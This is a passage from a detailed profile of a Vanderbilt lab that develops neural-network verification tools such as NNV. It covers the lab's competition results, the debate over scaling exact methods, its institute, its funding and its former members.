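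The biggest change is a mode that offers probabilistic guarantees instead of certain ones. Navid Hashemi, Johnson and colleagues developed it for segmentation networks and published it in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The program runs the network on random inputs and trains a simpler model to imitate it. It then measures the simpler model's errors on fresh samples and widens that model's reachable set to allow for them. In a test on an object detector, Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 fresh samples per property, which gave at least 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of random inputs would produce outputs inside the set. If an error bound failed for one input in 1,000, about nine of the 9,230 samples should exceed it, so a bound that far fewer samples exceed probably fails less often than that.

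Checking each of the three properties took about two minutes, and the time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run. The computed set may leave out some real outputs, so it is not an over-approximation. The guarantee also holds only for inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and could look for the one in a thousand that the guarantee doesn't cover.

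The lab also verifies the explicit rules used alongside a neural network. A behaviour tree, a format roboticists adopted from video games, breaks a task into conditions and actions. In 2022 Bernard Serbinowski and Johnson presented BehaVerify, which translates these trees into the input language of an existing verifier, and they checked a tree with more than 100 nodes. Systems that combine explicit rules with learned components are called neurosymbolic. A later DARPA programme on these systems, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, helped fund NNV3.

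### The competitions

Johnson co-founded two yearly competitions that let others compare these tools. One is the neural-control category of ARCH-COMP, which began in 2019 and tests networks that control a machine, as in the cruise-control example. Its organizers don't rank the tools. NNV took part in the early editions and as recently as 2025. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four entrants, not including NNV, although three of the report's writers are from the lab.

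The other is VNN-COMP, the Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which began in 2020 and tests verification tools on standalone networks. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) reported in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that twelve teams entered the second edition. The organizers run every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost, which matters because some organizers, including Johnson, also enter tools.

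In 2026 a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. The organizers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each of 24 sets of problems got 100. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results for the main track, in which 13 tools competed:

| Place | Tool | Main institution | Score | Problems solved (of 3,373) |
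|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | CEA-List | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 8 | n2v | Vanderbilt University | 984.5 | 1,677 |

NNV scored about half as much as the winner. It also came fourth of six in a smaller track for less popular problems, with 271.3 points against 600. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, where NeuralSAT gave 94. The lab's second entry, n2v, is a new version of NNV in Python.

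The best tools pass bounds through the network on graphics processors and split the problem into smaller cases only where the bounds are too loose. NNV's star-set methods run on ordinary processors. NNV first looks for a counterexample by simulation, then tries relaxed star sets, then tighter ones, and uses the exact method only when the others fail and the network is small enough. For larger networks it can use the probabilistic mode, so some of the 1,028 properties that NNV reported as true may have only statistical support, not a proof.

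Vibecheck, which uses star sets among other techniques, came closest to the winner. Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

### Do exact methods scale?

The main criticism of exact verification is that it takes too long on large networks. The 2^N worst case is one reason to expect this, and tests on ACAS Xu show it happening even at 300 neurons. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) found NNV's exact method efficient on properties 3 and 4, but it did not finish every test. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023), a separate implementation of exact star sets ran out of time on three networks for property 2. Duong and colleagues point out in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* that memory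 is also a problem.

In 2019 the lab replied that the worst case rarely happens. The test supports this, since 300 neurons could in theory have produced 2^300 stars but produced only 421. Tran and colleagues also argued that researchers need exact results to find out how loose the approximations are. That is a good reason to keep an exact method for small networks, but it doesn't make large ones easier to verify.

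The lab's own recent results support the critics. Tumlin and colleagues ran NNV3 on 20 ACAS Xu problems for property 3, with a limit of 15 minutes each. The exact method proved 8 and timed out on 9, while the approximate star method proved 10 and took 0.7 seconds on average. Yet in 2020 the exact method finished all 45 networks on the same property, on an older computer. Differences in settings may explain the discrepancy.

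Exact answers take a lot of computing time for the leading tools as well. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for image classifiers, and 2,994 of them were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. But that is only 5%, and the networks were much larger than those in ACAS Xu, so better algorithms have clearly made far larger networks practical to verify.

Since 2019 the lab has mostly responded by giving weaker answers where it can't get exact ones, first with relaxed bounds and then with probabilities. It also emphasizes range over speed. Tumlin and colleagues concede that specialized tools may beat NNV on particular benchmarks, but argue that none supports as many kinds of network and requirement. Still, NNV3 has a large gap in its range. Its star-set methods can't yet handle attention, the core mechanism of the transformers behind today's language models, while α,β-CROWN already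 supports transformers.

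## What is the lab's place in ISIS, and where have its people gone?

DARPA funded part of the neural-network work through large projects run jointly by several professors at Vanderbilt's Institute for Software Integrated Systems (ISIS), where VeriVITAL is located.

### An institute for model-based design

János Sztipanovits founded ISIS in March 1998 with a group of five researchers. By its 25th anniversary it had more than 150 people, according to Vanderbilt University's *Institute for Software Integrated Systems celebrates 25 years of growth*. Sztipanovits was director until 2022 and now sits on the institute's executive council (Capps, 2026, *János Sztipanovits*). Sandeep Neema is the current director. Both have also managed research programmes at DARPA, where Neema's added AI to older model-based methods.

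Gabor Karsai, another senior member, led both DARPA projects in which Johnson took part. Karsai also heads Vanderbilt's side of a partnership with Oak Ridge National Laboratory to check the reliability of AI for national security.

The institute specialises in model-based design. Engineers first describe a system in a model, which can cover the software, the processor that runs it and the physical process it controls. They use the model to look for faults before they build anything, and they often generate part of the software from it.

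Johnson's Arlington tools suited this approach. HyST translates models between verification programs, and Hynger and SLforge both work with Simulink models. A proof about a model is also more useful when the software comes from that model, because the two have fewer ways to differ.

According to the institute, the founders of ISIS could have named it for "Model Integrated Computing", but they wanted a name that would outlast any one method. The institute now combines models with neural networks and other methods that learn from data, much as the lab does. In September 2026 Vanderbilt renamed it the Institute for Convergent Software Integrated Systems, or ICONS. "Convergent" refers to work that joins computing with fields such as medicine and policy.

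### One lab, two affiliations

Johnson is a professor in the Department of Computer Science and a senior research scientist at ISIS. The department runs the courses and the doctoral programme. The institute gives the lab space in its building on Music Row and brings together professors who can bid for large projects as a team. Other professors have similar arrangements. Abhishek Dubey, for example, is an associate professor of computer science and directs the SCOPE lab at ISIS.

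*Vanderbilt to establish a college dedicated to computing, AI and data science* (2024) announced what became the College of Connected Computing. By October 2025, the computer science department had moved there. The institute still describes itself as part of the School of Engineering, so the lab now has ties to both. Johnson also holds a secondary appointment in electrical and computer engineering, which remains in the School of Engineering.

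The new college followed a hiring drive that began in 2020. Sztipanovits told Capps that the drive doubled the size of the computer science department and the number of its professors affiliated with ISIS.

Johnson has also directed a doctoral programme with more than 150 students since 2023, and became associate dean for graduate education in 2025. Enrolment in Johnson's course on automated verification rose from nine students in spring 2017 to 32 in spring 2025.

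### The three large projects

Johnson was a co-investigator on three projects led by colleagues at the institute. The amounts and dates come from Johnson's CV of October 2025:

| Project | Funder | Leader | Whole award | Period | Investigators named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science of Security Lablet | Department of Defense | Xenofon Koutsoukos | $14.75 million | September 2017 to August 2022 | 17 |
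| Assurance-Based Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems | DARPA, Assured Autonomy | Gabor Karsai | $7.2 million | April 2018 to January 2023 | 5 |
| Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems | DARPA, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) | Gabor Karsai | $5.67 million | March 2023 to February 2027 | 5 |

The Lablet was a research centre on the security of cyber-physical systems, shared by Vanderbilt, Berkeley, MIT and the University of Texas at Dallas. Its investigators included a psychologist and a political scientist. Johnson's website gives its dates as 2018 to 2023, a year later than the CV does.

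It is hard to tell what the lab did for the Lablet. Johnson's talks may offer a clue, since in October 2018 he spoke on both safety and security and discussed hyperproperties, which are requirements about how several runs of a system compare. For example, two runs that differ only in a secret password should look the same to an outsider. You can't tell from one run whether a system meets this requirement, whereas one run can be enough to show that the thermostat has broken its temperature limit.

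The lab's part in Assured Autonomy is clearer. The project aimed to gather evidence that machines with learned components are safe, and the lab supplied methods for verifying them. In October 2019, Tran, Johnson, Koutsoukos and colleagues published a paper on verifying systems whose controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. Johnson also presented the lab's verification tools at a December 2020 workshop on the programme's technologies.

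The ANSR project deals with neurosymbolic systems. Three papers from a conference in May 2025 show what the lab was doing on this subject:

- Nicholas Potteiger, Diego Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and Koutsoukos used real-time reachability, the method behind rtreach, for safe navigation by a neurosymbolic system.
- Serena Serbinowska and colleagues verified behaviour trees that include neural networks.
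- Samuel Sasaki and colleagues combined neural networks with automata and reported better reasoning than vision-language models, which take both images and text.

Johnson has also worked with Kevin Leach, another Vanderbilt computer scientist, on a $750,000 National Security Agency project to improve programs that detect malware. The largest award Johnson has led, also for $750,000, came from NSF and ran from October 2022 to September 2025. Johnson used it to study how to verify neural networks that analyse medical images, working with Ipek Oguz and Meiyi Ma.

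### How much of the money went to the lab?

Johnson puts the group's research funding since 2013 at about $34.45 million, with Johnson as lead investigator on about $4.5 million and co-investigator on $29.95 million. The co-investigator figure counts whole awards, including money that went to other groups. The ten co-investigator awards add up to $29.97 million at full value, and the three large projects make up 92% of that.

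Johnson doesn't list the lab's share of any of them. If every named investigator had received an equal part, the lab's share of the three large projects would have been about $3.4 million of the $27.6 million. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because research groups pay for different numbers of students and staff.

The $4.5 million is probably a little high too. The awards Johnson led reach that total only if they include $240,000 from the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry funding body, which Vanderbilt declined because of the award's intellectual property terms. The total also includes the full value of Johnson's first Young Investigator award, although it is listed on his website as ending in 2017, two years early. The total is $4.2 million without the declined award and $3.9 million without either award.

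Adding the estimated $3.4 million and the full value of the seven smaller joint awards gives at most about $10 million. That total depends on the equal split, but it is probably a better guide to the lab's size than $34 million.

### Who moved from Arlington, and who stayed

When Johnson left Arlington in August 2016, the group had four doctoral students and three postdoctoral researchers. One of the students, Hoang-Dung Tran, moved to Vanderbilt, as did the postdocs Weiming Xiang and Andrew Sogokon. Johnson's website lists all three only under Vanderbilt, but Tran started in spring 2015, Xiang in November 2015 and Sogokon in January 2016, all before Johnson had a job at Vanderbilt.

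The other three students stayed at Arlington and earned their degrees there. Two of them had second advisers at Arlington: Omar Beg worked with Ali Davoudi, and Shafiul Chowdhury with Christoph Csallner. Luan Viet Nguyen was already a third-year doctoral student. The third postdoc, Khaza Anuarul Hoque, left for Oxford and later became an assistant professor at the University of Missouri.

By October 2025 Johnson had supervised ten completed doctorates:

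| Name | Degree from | Years | Dissertation title or topic | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar Beg | Arlington | 2014–2017 | Reachability analysis of power electronics | Assistant professor, University of Texas Permian Basin |
| Luan Viet Nguyen | Arlington | 2014–2018 | Specifications for cyber-physical systems | Postdoc, University of Pennsylvania |
| Shafiul Chowdhury | Arlington | 2015–2019 | Randomized testing of development software | Research scientist, Facebook |
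| Hoang-Dung Tran | Vanderbilt | 2015–2020 | Verification of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems | Assistant professor, University of Nebraska–Lincoln |
| Patrick Musau | Vanderbilt | 2017–2022 | Safety assurance of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems | Not listed |
| Nathaniel Hamilton | Vanderbilt | 2017–2022 | Safe and robust reinforcement learning | Not listed |
| Xiaodong Yang | Vanderbilt | 2017–2022 | Reachability analysis and repair of neural networks | Research scientist, Visa Research |
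| Diego Manzanas Lopez | Vanderbilt | 2017–2022 | Learning and verification of systems with neural networks | Postdoc in the lab |
| Tianshu Bao | Vanderbilt | 2017–2023 | Partial differential equations in physics-informed machine learning | Postdoc in the lab |
| Neelanjana Pal | Vanderbilt | 2019–2023 | Robustness of neural networks for time series | Not listed |

Pal may have finished a little later, since Johnson's website gives spring 2024.

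The dissertation subjects changed with the lab's research. None of the three Arlington dissertations was about neural networks, while all seven from Vanderbilt dealt with machine learning. Five of the seven Vanderbilt students arrived in the summer and autumn of 2017, around the time of the group's first neural-network paper. Only one of the five, Hamilton, had a previous degree in computer science. Musau came from physics and applied mathematics, Manzanas Lopez from physics, Yang from mechanical engineering and Bao from applied mathematics.

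Three of the four students who began at Arlington became assistant professors, including Nguyen, who went to the University of Dayton after a second postdoc at Notre Dame. None of the six who began at Vanderbilt had a professorship listed by October 2025, but most had finished only two or three years earlier.

### Hoang-Dung Tran

Tran's early work was on power electronics. In December 2014 Nguyen, Tran and Johnson published a paper on controlling an inverter that converts direct current from solar panels into alternating current. By 2017 Tran was working on linear systems with too many variables to verify directly. The method was to verify a smaller system in place of the original.

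Tran then worked with Xiang and Johnson on the first neural-network paper and led the work on star sets. This work changed the direction of the doctorate. Johnson still lists its topic as distributed cyber-physical systems, the subject of the paper on groups of machines that check their own safety, but the finished dissertation was titled *Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. In 2021 it won the outstanding dissertation award of the IEEE Technical Committee on Cyber-Physical Systems. In January 2025 Saigon International University gave Tran a gold prize in computer science for the same work.

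After finishing the doctorate, Tran became an assistant professor at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and kept working on the lab's software. From October 2022 to March 2025, Tran and Johnson led a joint NSF project to make NNV more useful to industry. Vanderbilt's share was $100,000. Tran also worked with Nguyen, Johnson and Vijay Gupta on a 2023 paper that used real-time reachability to control groups of machines safely. Three members of the Arlington group were thus still developing one of its main methods seven years after the move.

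### Diego Manzanas Lopez

Manzanas Lopez earned a physics degree from Presbyterian College in 2017 and joined the lab that autumn. Less than two years later, Manzanas Lopez was first author of the first report on ARCH-COMP's neural-control category, which Johnson co-founded. Manzanas Lopez's 2022 dissertation covered learning a model of a system from data and verifying the result.

Manzanas Lopez stayed on as a postdoc in autumn 2022 and still held that post in October 2025. Early results from the postdoc included NNV 2.0 and a 2023 comparison of verification methods for networks that keep aircraft from colliding, written with Tran, Johnson, Stanley Bak and Kerianne Hobbs.

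In 2024 and 2025 Manzanas Lopez also published papers on fairness, malware, video and behaviour trees with all five of the lab's current doctoral students. Doctoral students leave after about five years, and NNV has been in development since 2018, so someone who has known the code almost from the start is valuable to the students who take it over.

### The other postdocs

Xiang came to the group with a doctorate from Southwest Jiaotong University in China and a background in switched systems. Xiang, first author on the 2017 paper, was central to the group's turn to neural networks. In August 2019, Xiang left for a faculty post at Augusta University in Georgia.

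Sogokon, who had a doctorate from Edinburgh, worked on liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, such as an aircraft landing. Safety requires only that something bad never happens, so a controller that keeps every aircraft on the ground would be safe but would fail the liveness requirement. Sogokon left for Carnegie Mellon University in May 2017 and later became a lecturer in Britain.

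Joel Rosenfeld joined the lab at Vanderbilt in August 2017 and left two years later for the mathematics and statistics department of the University of South Florida. From 2020 to 2024, he, Johnson and Rushikesh Kamalapurkar led an NSF project on working out a system's equations from recordings of its behaviour. Engineers need these equations to verify a system, but don't always have them.

### The lab in October 2025

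By then the lab had three postdocs and five doctoral students. Two of the postdocs, Bao and Manzanas Lopez, were former students. The third, Navid Hashemi, arrived in spring 2025 and worked on the probabilistic guarantees now in NNV.

The doctoral students work on a wider range of subjects than their predecessors. Serbinowska, who joined in 2019, studies hyperproperties. Preston Robinette works on steganography, the hiding of messages inside files such as images, and on watermarks for neural networks. Thuy Dung (Judy) Nguyen, whom Leach co-advises, works on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Sasaki studies how to check learned systems while they run.

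Anne Tumlin works on fairness in graph neural networks, which process data about connections, such as who knows whom. Tumlin's second adviser is Tyler Derr, another Vanderbilt computer scientist. Tumlin holds a fellowship from the US Department of Energy, and Robinette holds one from the Department of Defense. Johnson values each at $500,000 and leaves both out of the grant totals. Tumlin and Sasaki are the first two names on the 2026 paper on NNV3.
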